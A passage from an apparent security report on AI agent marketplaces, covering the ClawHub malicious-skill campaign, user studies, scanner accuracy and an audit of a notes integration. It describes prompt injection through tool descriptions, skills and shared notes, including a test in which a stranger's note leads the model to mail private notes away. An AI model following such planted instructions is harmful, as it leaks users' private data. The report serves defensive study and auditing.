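If marketplaces don't filter out malicious servers, users have to do it themselves. Song and colleagues' second experiment used a mock marketplace to test whether they can. Most of the 20 participants were developers, researchers or students. The marketplace listed 13 servers, including the four malicious ones, according to the paper's description of the method (the figures in its introduction add up to 12). The researchers asked participants to choose servers for a travel-planning agent and didn't mention any danger. Fifteen of the 20, or 75 percent, chose at least one malicious server. Participants picked about three servers each,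 and picking three of the 13 at random would include a malicious one about 71 percent of the time. So the participants' judgement seems to have given them no protection.

The researchers then revealed that four servers were malicious and asked participants to find them. One person found all four and eight found none. In total, participants made 23 of 80 possible correct identifications, even though 14 participants relied mainly on reading the source code. Experience helped somewhat. The six participants with security roles found 2.2 servers on average, though one of them found none, and the others averaged 0.7. Finally, the researchers identified the malicious servers and asked how each attack worked. Nobody explained all four correctly, and only one person explained the rug pull.

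These figures are rough because they come from 20 people. Ordinary users would probably do worse, because most can't read code. But people may take less care in a mock marketplace than when they install software on their own computers.

The interviews afterwards suggest that a wrong label can do more harm than no label. At least 14 participants said that star ratings, verified icons and a platform's security assurances increase their trust and make them less vigilant. Nine said they stopped reading warnings and permission requests closely after the first few uses. A label like Glama's could lead these people to skip the little checking they would otherwise do.

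In the third experiment, attacks through hostile outside content succeeded in 81 percent of attempts, poisoned descriptions in 64 percent and puppet attacks in 52 percent. The five models tested were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

These experiments show what an attacker could have done, but not how many attackers were trying. Li and Gao searched the tool descriptions on four indexes that summer and found suspicious text in only 18 servers, most of which were demonstrations of attacks. Because they searched for words and labels from a list, they would have missed a carefully worded attack. Even so, there was little sign in mid-2025 that many people were poisoning tool descriptions on open lists. The clearest evidence of real attacks came half a year later and involved skills.

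### ClawHub

ClawHub is a marketplace for skills, used mainly with OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that can access its user's files, passwords and accounts. In early February 2026, a security team called OpenSourceMalware documented a coordinated campaign of malicious skills aimed at users of OpenClaw and of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) at the security company Snyk call it the first such campaign in the real world. They published their own count on February 5.

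The Snyk team scanned all 3,984 skills that ClawHub had hosted up to February 3, using a program that combines fixed rules with judgments from language models. The team then checked some of the flagged skills by hand but did not have time to check them all. The published counts differ widely because they measure different things.

| Count | What it measures | Who counted, and how |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30 | Malicious skills in one campaign | OpenSourceMalware documented the campaign |
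| 534 | Skills with at least one critical warning | Snyk's scanner flagged them automatically |
| 76 | Skills with a confirmed malicious payload | Snyk's staff checked flagged skills by hand |
| 8 | Confirmed malicious skills that users could still install | Snyk looked for the 76 on ClawHub at publication |

The figure of 76 is the most reliable. It is probably too low as a count of malicious listings, because many flagged skills still awaited a manual check. But it overstates the number of separate attacks, because Snyk counted skills again when they were republished under new names, and one party had produced more than 40 skills on the same pattern. The figure of 534 includes skills that may only be carelessly written or wrongly flagged. Snyk makes the scanner and recommends it to readers, so it benefits when the problem looks large.

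By the time Snyk published its report, 68 of the 76 skills were no longer available on ClawHub. Users had been able to install them before they were removed, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that many malicious skills had significant download counts by then. They also warn that publishers can inflate those counts, so popularity is a poor guide to safety. Some of the eight remaining skills followed patterns that researchers had already reported publicly. Two of the eight took "no malicious action per se", according to the report, but they inserted hidden text into the agent's communications and tried to weaken its safeguards.

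One of the main techniques was to keep the malware outside the skill. The installation instructions had the agent download it from another site, so the files on ClawHub didn't contain it. All 76 confirmed malicious skills triggered Snyk's detector for suspicious downloads, and 91 percent of them also used prompt injection, often to make the agent accept code that a person would refuse. Ordinary malware scanners aren't designed to recognise persuasive text as part of an attack.

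The Snyk team advised marketplaces to scan skills at submission and to hold any with a critical warning until a person had reviewed it. On ClawHub, reviewers would have had to examine about one skill in seven.

ClawHub's listings now include results from a scanner called ClawScan, which examines a skill's instructions, metadata and installation details but doesn't run the skill, according to ClawHub's audit page *Agent Security Harness*. The skill on that page installs a separate package from PyPI. ClawScan accurately warned that the package was not among the files it had reviewed, but it left the hardest part of the check to users, advising them to examine the code before using it in sensitive environments.

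OpenClaw has a similar page for a plugin, which shows the verdicts of two scanners and warns that a benign result "does not guarantee the plugin is risk-free". Another marketplace, skills.sh, displays verdicts from Snyk. Its *Security Audit* (2026) gives a skill named `deepseek` a "Fail" because the skill's instructions could expose the user's secret key. These pages are much more informative than "safe to use" because they give the reasons for a verdict. But they protect only people who read them, and nearly half of Song and colleagues' participants had stopped paying close attention to warnings.

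### Open lists in late 2026

In October 2026, OX published a survey of 15,465 public MCP servers in five registries, summarized in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), a contributed article by the head of OX's research team. Many servers shared a host, leaving 5,095 distinct host names. Of these, 15.6 percent led to machines outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. Another 0.45 percent, or about 23, used services that let people make a program on their personal computer publicly accessible. A further 2.3 percent no longer led anywhere, and six of those were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. Whoever registered one would receive requests from any agent still set to call the old server.

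None of these figures measures malice. A server isn't dangerous just because it's in Germany, and a German company might worry more about the servers in the United States. The expired domains are a clearer failing, since a registry could find them with a simple automatic check.

OX says that GitHub's registry blocked its test server, and the official registry checks who controls a name. OX's conclusion that it found "no guardrails and no review" in these marketplaces is therefore too strong as a description of open lists in general. The article's more useful point is that remote servers can run code completely different from what their public repositories show, so even index staff who read every repository couldn't vouch for those servers.

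The Chinese AI company DeepSeek is planning its own marketplace. In August it released DeepSeek Harness, an open-source program for running agents. DeepSeek uses "plugin" more broadly than OpenAI and Anthropic do, to mean any replaceable part of the program, including the model, the storage and the sandbox, which limits what an agent can reach. A reviewer of DeepSeek plugins might therefore have to assess the sandbox that is supposed to contain the other plugins.

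By early November, Harness had about 35,000 third-party plugins. DeepSeek then announced that it would improve its plugin security mechanisms and build an official marketplace to make plugins easier to upload and find, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek Harness*, a report on a Chinese technology site. The reports of the announcement give no rules for review. The Business Times' *DeepSeek’s AI agent platform hits 1.54 million daily users* adds that the company had disclosed no further details, and Exame's *DeepSeek Harness chega a 1,54 milhão de usuários por dia* (2026) says the marketplace had no launch date. So it's too early to say whether DeepSeek will run an open list with labels or a directory of reviewed plugins.

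DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy* tells users to install only plugins, MCP servers and skills that come from trusted sources and "have been reviewed". It doesn't say who should review them. A user without a security team will have trouble following this advice.

### Open listing or gatekeeping?

Open listing is especially valuable to small developers. A student who has written a tool for searching a library catalogue can submit it to an index with little more than a name and a GitHub address, without the test account, test cases and video that OpenAI requires. Open lists also accept harmless products that the directories exclude for commercial reasons, and they let a community grow quickly. Harness gained its 35,000 plugins in less than three months, and about 60 percent of its active users have built or installed at least one, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek Harness reports over 1.5 million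 daily active users*.

Openness also allows outside scrutiny. Snyk could scan every skill on ClawHub, and Li and Gao could study thousands of servers, because the files were public.

The case for gatekeeping is that users can't do these checks well themselves. Red Hat (2026), a software company, points out in its advice to developers of Claude Code plugins that installing a plugin gives its developer the same access the user has. The user also has to trust every step in how the developer builds and releases the software. Without guardrails on the platform, the user's safety depends on that developer's discipline. Few people can judge this from a listing, and most of the technically trained participants in Song and colleagues' study failed even with the source code. A platform can do the check once for everybody, and 80 percent of the participants thought that platforms should.

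A large AI company could afford to have someone spend an hour reviewing each plugin, although a small index probably couldn't. For DeepSeek's 35,000 plugins, that would take about 20 people working for a year. Updates would add to the work, and an hour might not be enough to find a well-hidden attack. The usual objection to manual review is its cost, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider such review infeasible for a marketplace with thousands of skills.

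An earlier generation of stores suggests that a promise of review isn't enough either. *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2024) covers 786,036 apps collected from six stores over five months, most of them from OpenAI's GPT Store. The apps were mainly customised chatbots, and only about 3 percent of the GPT Store apps checked for outside services had usable details of one. Two of the stores, OpenAI's and Coze, said they reviewed apps regularly. Yet the researchers found 15,146 apps across the six stores with misleading descriptions, 1,366 that collected sensitive personal data against their privacy policies, and 616 that could help with tasks such as writing malware or phishing messages. During the study 5,462 apps disappeared, but only 132 were likely removed for policy violations.

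These numbers don't give a reliable rate for the stores as a whole, because Hou and colleagues could obtain the instructions of only about 7 percent of the apps. They blame much of the problem on the number of apps, which exceeds three million in the GPT Store alone.

Anyone who can prove control of a name may publish in the official MCP registry. Host applications and private mirrors copy its records and can offer their users a curated selection. This compromise would let a small developer publish at once and a hospital limit its staff to integrations that its own reviewers had approved. People whose host application or employer does no such filtering would still have to judge each server for themselves.

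## How accurate are automated scanners?

OpenAI, Anthropic and several open marketplaces use scanners to help decide what to list, label or send to a reviewer. A scanner is a program that inspects an integration and flags signs of malice or weakness. Its recall is the share of harmful items it flags, its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are right. Researchers published many of these figures in 2026, mostly for skills, because anyone can download a skill's files. In most of these tests, the scanners that caught nearly all the harmful skills also flagged many harmless ones.

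### Three ways to scan

Suppose the notes company publishes a skill with a small script. The script reads the user's secret key for the notes service from the computer's settings and sends it to the service to sign in. A scanner has to tell this script apart from a nearly identical one that a thief could put in a skill to send the key somewhere else.

One method is to analyse the files without running them. A pattern scanner searches for text that often appears in attacks, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. Data-flow analysis follows a value from where the program reads it to where it uses it, so it can detect that the secret key ends up in a message to an outside address. These scans take little computing power, produce the same result every time, and are good at finding clearly defined faults. For *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a survey of MCP servers,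 one person checked 42 pattern-scanner reports that a server did not specify exact versions of its outside packages, and agreed with 39 of them. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes a tool that combines data-flow analysis with a test run to confirm each suspected flaw. The tool raised no false alarms on a set of servers without known flaws of the relevant kind.

Malicious behavior is harder to define than a missing version number. A pattern that detects code reading a secret key matches a notes company's legitimate script as well as a thief's, and data-flow analysis shows the key leaving the computer in both cases. A skill can also do harm without any code, by asking the agent in plain English to reveal private information. The scan covers only the files in the package, so it misses anything the skill downloads later.

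A second method is to have a language model read the skill and judge it. The model may recognise that it makes sense to send the key to the notes service's own address. But its verdict depends partly on chance and on how the prompt is worded. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the same skills through a model three times and got identical verdicts for 94.5 percent of them. With three different wordings of the prompt, the verdicts agreed 91 percent of the time. The choice of model matters more. According to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), a scanner called skill-vetter caught 66 percent of the malicious skills in one test collection when it ran on GPT-5.4, and 91 percent when it ran on DeepSeek-V4. In other collections, GPT-5.4 caught the most.

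A model can also assess only the information it is given. *VIPER-MCP* tested a Cisco scanner that has a model read the descriptions of an MCP server's tools but not the code. The scanner labelled legitimate tools unsafe merely because they could do powerful things.

The third method is to run the skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't reach real accounts or data, and record what happens. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent run each skill in a sandbox for up to five minutes. They logged the agent's output, the programs it started, its network traffic and any changes to files. They told the agent to skip dangerous steps and note what it skipped, so the log could show a skill's harmful instructions without the agent carrying them out. For the notes skill, the log might show where the script tried to send the key.

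A sandbox run can miss harm that appears only under other conditions. The agent also chooses which steps to try, so a second run might produce different evidence.

A scanner can often examine much less of a remote MCP server, because the code stays with the publisher. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) includes a test of Cisco's MCP scanner on the tool lists from about 1,900 sessions. The scanner used fixed patterns and no language model. It flagged 15.9 percent of the harmful sessions and 16.3 percent of the harmless ones, so its flags didn't help distinguish the two. OpenAI's and Anthropic's scanners may well be better, but they can't inspect a remote server's code either.

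Scanners that examine one skill at a time also miss harm that arises when skills work together. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to find such cases by recording what each skill can read, change or send, then searching for dangerous chains. More than 90 percent of the most popular skills it examined on ClawHub failed its audit, which covers single skills as well as chains. A marketplace could hardly use such a strict test to decide what to list.

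### Five scanners, 27,111 skills

The widest comparison of scanners is *Context Matters*, in which Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 distinct skills from ClawHub, Skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub. They gathered the verdicts that the marketplaces displayed and ran two more scanners, Cisco's open-source Skill Scanner and a judge based on GPT-5.3.

Scanners flagged from 3.8 percent of skills (the security company Socket's scanner on Skills.sh) to 41.9 percent (OpenClaw's own scanner on ClawHub). Part of this gap could reflect real differences between the marketplaces, but scanners also differed widely on the same marketplace. On ClawHub, Cisco's scanner flagged 16.7 percent of skills, while the GPT-5.3 judge flagged 38.8 percent.

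Five scanners all examined the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of these skills, or 31 percent, but all five flagged only 33. For 6,032 skills, only one scanner raised a flag. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because each scanner has its own rules and definition of risk. But if all five are looking for the same thing, a flag from only one means either one false alarm or four misses. A user who sees one warning on a listing can't tell from it whether other scanners would agree.

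Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that many flags were false alarms, because scanners usually look at a skill without the software project it belongs to. A skill that reads passwords looks much less alarming when it is part of a well-documented password manager. To test this, they took skills that both Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 judge had flagged as serious, randomly sampled 3,000 skill-repository pairs, and were able to download 2,887. A language model then compared each skill with parts of its repository's documentation and code, and only 15 pairs (0.52 percent) still looked suspicious.

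The true share of malicious skills in the ecosystem could be higher or lower than 0.52 percent. The sample contained only skills that two scanners had already flagged, so it left out any malicious skill that either of them had missed. It also left out ClawHub, where the Snyk team had found its malicious skills, because skills there come without a GitHub repository to read. The researchers counted a pair as suspicious only if the skill matched its repository and the repository looked suspicious, so a malicious skill in an otherwise respectable project would have passed.

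The evidence that most of the alarms were false is better, but not conclusive. Two researchers read 18 of the flagged repositories and judged all of them benign. The sample is so small that up to 18 percent of the flagged repositories could still be malicious (based on a 95 percent interval calculated for this report). The researchers also relied on what was visible in the repositories and did not run the skills.

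### Vulnerable or malicious?

Some of the most alarming figures count weaknesses rather than attacks. In December 2025 Liu and colleagues collected skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They scanned 31,132 of them and reported that 26.1 percent had at least one "vulnerability". They use the word for deliberate malware, careless code and patterns that someone could misuse, and they say their method can't reliably separate these. A skill that steals passwords would count, and so would a notes skill that always fetches the newest version of an outside package, because an attacker who took over the package could reach the skill's users.

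The scan used broad patterns and ready-made text classifiers to pick out candidates, then a language model to filter them. The researchers checked the results against 200 skills that two security experts had labelled by hand. The patterns alone caught 91.2 percent of the vulnerable skills, with a precision of 71.4 percent. Adding the language model raised precision to 86.7 percent but lowered recall to 82.5 percent. Allowing for these errors and for the model's inconsistency, the researchers estimated the true share of vulnerable skills at between 23 and 30 percent.

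They also found what they call high-severity patterns in 5.2 percent of skills, and say that these strongly suggest malicious intent. However, they rate severity by the pattern alone, without evidence about the particular developer. Reading stored credentials counts as high severity, yet a legitimate tool may have to do it. Among skills for security testing, 67.4 percent had some vulnerability, since such tools do dangerous things on purpose.

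*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) used a much stricter standard than the earlier study. Researchers used static analysis to find suspicious skills, then ran those skills in a sandbox and reviewed them by hand. Of 25,187 skills from skills.rest, 814 looked suspicious and 21 proved malicious. The malicious skills were 0.08 percent of the total, about one-sixtieth of the share with high-severity patterns in the earlier study. The true number was probably higher, because the researchers didn't run skills that static analysis hadn't flagged, and marketplaces may already have removed some malicious ones. But these omissions would have to be very large to explain the difference between the two studies.

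A reviewer can't choose the right response from a verdict of "unsafe" alone, because the two problems need different responses. If the notes company's skill has an outdated package, the reviewer can ask the company to update it. If the skill secretly copies notes to a stranger, the reviewer should refuse it and look at everything else from the same publisher.

### Tests with known answers

Measuring recall requires a collection of skills in which the malicious ones are already known. Truong-Le and colleagues assembled 700 skills from three public sources. They used 560 to develop their system and choose settings, and kept 140 for the final test, 80 malicious and 60 benign. They tested three existing scanners, one of them in two versions, and their own pipeline, in which a group of language-model agents evaluates the findings from a pattern scan and a sandbox run. They also ran the pipeline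 with some of the evidence removed.

| System | Malicious skills flagged, of 80 | Benign skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor (patterns) | 26 | 17 |
| YARA (patterns) | 73 | 49 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, default | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a small language model | 68 | 40 |
| The pipeline, with the skill's content only | 54 | 21 |
| The pipeline, with content and pattern findings | 28 | 3 |
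| The pipeline, with content and sandbox evidence | 63 | 5 |
| The full pipeline | 68 | 5 |

Cisco's default scanner had a recall of 0.91 but flagged more than half of the benign skills. The full pipeline had a recall of 0.85 and flagged only five benign skills. The difference in recall is five skills out of 80, which could easily be chance, but the difference in false alarms is too large to be chance.

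Sandbox evidence made the biggest difference. Adding a record of what happened in the sandbox to the skill's content let the agents catch nine more malicious skills and cut false alarms from 21 to five. Pattern findings by themselves made the agents so cautious about raising an alarm that they missed 52 of the 80 malicious skills, but adding those findings to the sandbox evidence helped the agents catch five more. The researchers didn't test why.

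*SkillSentry* (2026) also suggests that running a skill helps. Its scanner records each of the skill's effects, then checks whether the effect disappears when the skill is switched off and whether the advertised task requires it. The notes company's script would pass, because signing in requires sending the key to the notes service. On a large benchmark, the scanner caught 96 percent of harmful skills and wrongly flagged 4 percent of benign ones. Scanners that relied on a language model or agent to judge code and descriptions wrongly flagged between 43 and 54 percent of benign skills.

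In both studies the researchers tested their own system, so independent tests could produce worse results. The comparison with Cisco's scanner was also uneven, because the pipeline's lead agents used a model with 122 billion parameters, while the model added to Cisco's scanner had eight billion. Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill in the sandbox only once, and nobody had independently checked the labels of many of the benign skills. Skills can also be wrongly labelled malicious. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* examined skills that scanners had apparently missed and found six in existing benchmarks that were labelled malicious but had no identifiable harmful content.

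One of the pipeline's five false alarms was a skill for looking up research, which received a final verdict of malware with a score of 92 out of 100. Its instructions had users install a vendor's software with a single command that downloads and runs it, and the skill used a secret key to sign in to an outside service. The sandbox score was below the malware threshold, and in one finding the agents described the installation command as a benign setup step. In other findings, they described the command as remote code execution and the use of the key as data theft.

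A scanner's accuracy can also vary greatly between tests. Four groups have tested Cisco's skill scanner. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) and *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) report two of these tests.

| Test | Version of Cisco's scanner | Malicious skills flagged | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SkillSentry* | With a language model | 97% | 43–54% (range for all scanners of this kind) |
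| Truong-Le and colleagues | Default | 91% | 55% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | With a small language model | 85% | 67% |
| Etteib and colleagues | Not specified | 15% | 0 of 13 |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Local analysis of files | 2.5% | 1.1% |

Settings probably explain part of the spread. When testing the default version, Truong-Le and colleagues classed a skill as "malicious" after a single alert, which produces many flags. The choice of test skills also matters. According to *MalSkillBench* (2026), 607 of 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub used the same basic trick, a fake prerequisite that the user or agent had to install first. A scanner that detects this trick will do very well on a collection full of such skills and may do badly on another. Cisco's scanner did not combine high recall with few false alarms in any of these tests.

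Some scanners achieve both high recall and high precision on particular benchmarks. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports that the scanner AI-Infra-Guard, running on the strongest models, had a recall near 100 percent and an F1 score above 0.98. F1 combines recall and precision into one number, and 1 is perfect. But the researchers who reported these scores also built the benchmark, and precision can fall sharply in a marketplace, where malicious skills are much rarer than in a benchmark.

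### When few submissions are harmful

In Truong-Le and colleagues' test, 57 percent of the skills were malicious, and 93 percent of the skills that the full pipeline flagged were in fact malicious. A directory would normally receive a much smaller share of harmful submissions. The following calculation applies the test's error rates to 10,000 submissions, assuming that 1 percent, or 100, are harmful.

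| Arithmetic on an assumed 1% harmful share | Full pipeline | Cisco's default scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful submissions flagged, of 100 | 85 | 91 |
| Harmless submissions flagged, of 9,900 | 825 | 5,445 |
| Total flags | 910 | 5,536 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 9% | Under 2% |

The pipeline performs equally well in both cases. It wrongly flags one harmless skill in 12, but the second case has 99 harmless skills for each harmful one, so false alarms far outnumber correct flags. About 53 percent of the pipeline's flags would be right if 10 percent of submissions were harmful, but only about 1 percent would be right if one in a thousand were.

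The assumed 1 percent is within the range that researchers have confirmed by hand. The Snyk team's 76 confirmed malicious skills were 1.9 percent of those on ClawHub. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned about 150,000 skills from seven registries and confirmed 400 as malicious, or about 0.3 percent, and the figure for skills.rest was 0.08 percent. These shares are minimums, because researchers reviewed only skills that a scanner had flagged. They also come from public marketplaces. A directory that verifies its publishers might attract fewer attackers, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a figure.

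The false-positive rates are also uncertain, because they come from only 60 benign skills. The pipeline raised five false alarms, a rate of 8.3 percent, but the Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a plausible range of 3.6 to 18 percent. In the example, that would mean about 360 to 1,790 false alarms, and between 4.5 and 19 percent of the pipeline's flags would be correct, compared with 1.4 to 2.1 percent for Cisco's default scanner. The pipeline is still clearly better, but "about 9 percent" is only a rough estimate of its share of correct flags. These ranges account for chance in the choice of the 60 skills, but not for a marketplace with different kinds of skills.

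Scanners can wrongly flag many benign skills. *SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to score each skill for maliciousness, and set a threshold meant to catch 99 percent of the harmful ones. In tests on new attacks, the model wrongly flagged 20 to 24 percent of benign skills when they came from familiar sources, and 56 to 64 percent when they came from sources absent from its training. In one of the new collections, the benign and malicious skills came from the same template and differed only in their commands, and the model flagged all 90 of each.

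A scanner that flags very little can avoid most false alarms, but it misses more malicious submissions. In Huang and colleagues' main test, GPT-5.5 at its ordinary threshold wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of benign skills and caught 72 percent of malicious ones. If 100 of 10,000 submissions were harmful, these rates imply that about half of its flags would be right and 28 harmful submissions would get through. GPT-5.5 caught only 43 percent of malicious skills from unfamiliar sources. When the researchers lowered the threshold until the language models they tested caught 99 percent of malicious skills in the main test, the models wrongly flagged at least 87 percent of benign ones.

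### Putting the review queue in order

With error rates like these, a directory should not let a scanner make the final decision. In the example, automatically rejecting every submission the full pipeline flags would stop 85 harmful submissions and turn away 825 harmless ones. Automatically approving the rest would publish the other 15 harmful submissions.

The pipeline would still be very useful for deciding what people should review first. About one in 11 of the 910 submissions it flags is harmful, compared with one in 100 overall and about one in 600 of those it passes. Liu and colleagues' experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each skill. At that speed, one person could review the 910 submissions in about six to 11 working weeks. Reviewing the 5,536 submissions flagged by Cisco's default scanner would take the same person most of a year at best, and only one in 61 would be harmful.

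Huang and colleagues draw the same conclusion about their own model, which they call "a triage stage rather than an alarm". Operators can use its score to rank submissions from most to least suspicious, and can move the threshold when reviewers have more time. The number of alerts would be a poor substitute for this score, because in Truong-Le and colleagues' test, YARA averaged 106 alerts for each benign skill and 60 for each malicious one.

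A first scan of every skill is affordable. Etteib and colleagues built a scanner called Locate-and-Judge, which has a small language model read the whole skill and measures which passages draw most of that model's attention. It sends the top five to a stronger model, which decides whether any of them is malicious. This works because harmful instructions must attract attention for an agent to follow them, and the stronger model doesn't have to find one bad line among pages of harmless text. Judging 134,934 skills from three marketplaces cost an estimated $34. Also checking each skill against its surrounding repository, as Holzbauer and colleagues did, costs about a cent per skill or less and could move probable false alarms down the review queue.

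Human review is the bottleneck. Etteib and colleagues had two researchers review 359 flagged skills. They confirmed 131 as malicious, classed 80 as security tools that could be used for attack or defence and 27 as false alarms, and could not agree on the other 121. The scanner's reported precision of 83 percent leaves out the security tools and the disputed cases. If those were all counted as not malicious, precision would be 36 percent. A directory would have to decide whether to allow each of these skills, so it needs a rule for borderline tools and someone with the authority to apply it.

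The same study shows why reviewers should look at some skills that the scanner has passed. Locate-and-Judge caught 62 of the 65 malicious skills in a sample of those reviewed, but most of the reviewed skills had been chosen because it flagged them, so it was bound to do well. In an earlier laboratory test, where the researchers had inserted the attacks themselves and knew where they all were, it caught 52 percent. It would catch even fewer if attackers studied it and learned to evade it.

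Registries that already use scanners have missed malicious skills or left them available. *MalSkills* confirmed 400 malicious skills, of which 262 were previously undisclosed and came from ClawHub, Skills.sh and Skills Directory, all of which say they run security checks. Some of the 262 may have carried a warning, since a marketplace can flag a skill and still list it. A directory that reviews only flagged submissions will learn how many of its alarms are false but not how many attacks it misses. To estimate the misses, it would also have to review a random sample of the submissions that passed. The sample would need to be large, because if one submission in 600 were harmful, a reviewer who checked 100 would probably find no harmful ones.

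## How can a developer or outside auditor vet an integration?

The purpose of an integration audit is to find out what the software does, who controls it and where its data goes. The audit should also leave a record that lets someone else check the conclusions. Scanners can help an auditor decide where to look, but they make too many errors to be used alone.

Suppose the notes company hires an outside auditor before it publishes its integration. The company gives the auditor the source code, a private copy of the server and two test accounts, one free and one paid. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asks for this much before listing a remote server.

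### Identify the software and its publisher

Test results apply only to the version that the auditor tested, so the auditor first records a hash of the code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files. The outside packages that the server uses need hashes too. Developers often accept any recent version of a package, so two copies of the server built a week apart can contain different code. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends tying each package to a hash instead of a range of versions. It also recommends a software bill of materials, which lists every component.

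The auditor then lists what the integration offers and what it connects to. The notes integration has three tools and uses 14 outside packages. Its sign-in screen lists permissions to read, share and edit notes. The code and settings contain three outside addresses, which belong to a database host, an email delivery service and an analytics company. The server may offer paying customers more tools, so the auditor saves the full tool list from each account, including the description of every argument.

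Next, the auditor finds out who publishes the integration and who runs it. The web domain, code repository and sign-in page should all belong to the notes company. The auditor also asks who can release a new version, since a contractor with that power could change what every user runs. Finally, the auditor checks whether anyone still maintains the software. Many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers, as the US National Security Agency (NSA) points out in its guidance *Security Design Considerations for AI-Driven Automation* (2026).

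A familiar name and working code don't prove who published a plugin. Iqbal and colleagues found two listings for a plugin called Upskillr in OpenAI's 2023 plugin store, with identical specifications but on different companies' domains. The plugin's functions matched one company's business. The other company's server didn't respond, and the researchers couldn't tell whether its copy was malicious.

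### Compare the descriptions with the code

For each tool, the auditor reads the description, finds the code that runs when a model calls the tool, and calls the tool to see whether the result matches.

The description of `share_note` is accurate, since the tool emails a copy of one note to one person. But an auditor reading the code can see that it checks only the format of the address, so the tool accepts any recipient. If a stranger's note leads the model to send the user's notes elsewhere, the server won't stop it. The only remaining safeguard is the host's consent prompt, which the user may have switched off. The Coalition for Secure AI warns developers not to rely on the model to call a powerful tool safely, because prompt injection can mislead a model and a weaker model may later replace it.

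People need to send notes to new addresses, so the company can't block all of those addresses. It could keep a list of approved recipients for each user, and let the user add to the list only on the company's own website. The user who wanted to send her sister the plumber's quote would have to approve her sister's address once. A model that had read a hostile note couldn't approve a stranger's address, because none of the tools could change the list.

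### Trace where the data goes

To trace the data, the auditor runs the private copy of the server and sends all its outgoing traffic through a proxy, a program that records each message before forwarding it. The proxy must decrypt the traffic, or the auditor will see only where each message went and how large it was. The auditor then puts a unique phrase in a dummy note, calls all three tools and searches the recorded messages for the phrase.

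After a call to `read_note`, the phrase appears in a message to the analytics company. The tool is sending that company the full text of every note a model opens. The auditor missed this when reading the code because the notes company's own code reports only that someone opened a note. An outside package adds the tool's whole reply to that report, following a setting it downloads when the server starts. The notes company's privacy policy mentions only usage statistics, and the company may not have known about the copies.

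The NSA recommends a filter that lets a server connect only to listed outside addresses. The filter would block a connection to an unlisted address, but it wouldn't stop this leak if the notes company had listed the analytics address. The auditor therefore also has to check the contents of messages to permitted addresses.

The model can also send a tool more information than the tool needs. Iqbal and colleagues gave ChatGPT a name, an email address, a date of birth and some health details, then asked it to arrange a trip with a plugin called Magic. According to Magic's description, ChatGPT didn't need to ask for personal information, but it sent the details anyway because they were already in the conversation. To test the notes integration for this, the auditor could mention an invented illness early in a chat, ask for the plumber's quote, and check whether the illness appears in the search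 words that reach the server.

### Cut the permissions and test the limits

None of the three tools edits notes, so the integration doesn't need permission to edit them. Removing that permission protects users even if every other check has missed something. The NSA attributes the leak of private GitHub files partly to users having given the GitHub integration blanket access to act for them in public and private repositories, when it could have asked for access to particular ones.

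The auditor then tests the server with dummy accounts that contain no real data. The tests cover requests that should work, requests that the server should refuse, and inputs designed to cause trouble.

| Kind of input | Test | Result that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | A user asks the model for the plumber's quote | The model finds and opens the right note |
| Normal | A search matches nothing | The server returns an empty list |
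| Forbidden | One account requests a note that belongs to the other, using its ID number | The server refuses |
| Forbidden | A user withdraws permission to share, and the auditor then calls `share_note` | The server refuses |
| Hostile | A call contains a malformed or enormous email address | The server returns a clear error and sends nothing |
| Hostile | A shared note contains instructions aimed at the model | The model reports the contents and takes no action on them |

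The auditor sends the forbidden requests straight to the server, not through the model as in OpenAI's required test cases.

One run is enough for the ownership check, because the server should apply the same rule every time. The hostile note needs many runs, since a model may ignore the note's instructions nine times and follow them on the tenth. If the attack fails in all 30 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10 percent (the upper limit of a 95 percent interval). If it fails in all 300, the limit falls to about 1 percent. These limits apply only to the model, host and wording tested, so an attacker who writes a better note may succeed more often.

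Software can do some of the probing. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, describes McpSafetyScanner, a tool in which AI agents act as hacker, auditor and supervisor. The agents probe a server through its own tools, look up related threats and write a report. They may suggest hostile inputs that a person wouldn't think of, but someone still has to reproduce each finding.

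Programs used to test an integration can have security flaws too. Anthropic tells developers to try each tool in a program called MCP Inspector before they submit a connector. According to the NSA, versions of MCP Inspector before 0.14.1 had a flaw that let attackers run code through crafted messages. An auditor should keep such programs up to date and run them on an isolated machine.

### Test it beside other common tools

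By this point the notes company has limited the recipients of `share_note`, stopped the analytics leak and removed the permission to edit. The auditor repeats the earlier tests on the new version, then connects another publisher's mail tool to the same host and adds a stranger's note that contains instructions aimed at the model. In some runs, the model opens the user's private notes and uses the mail tool to send them to the stranger.

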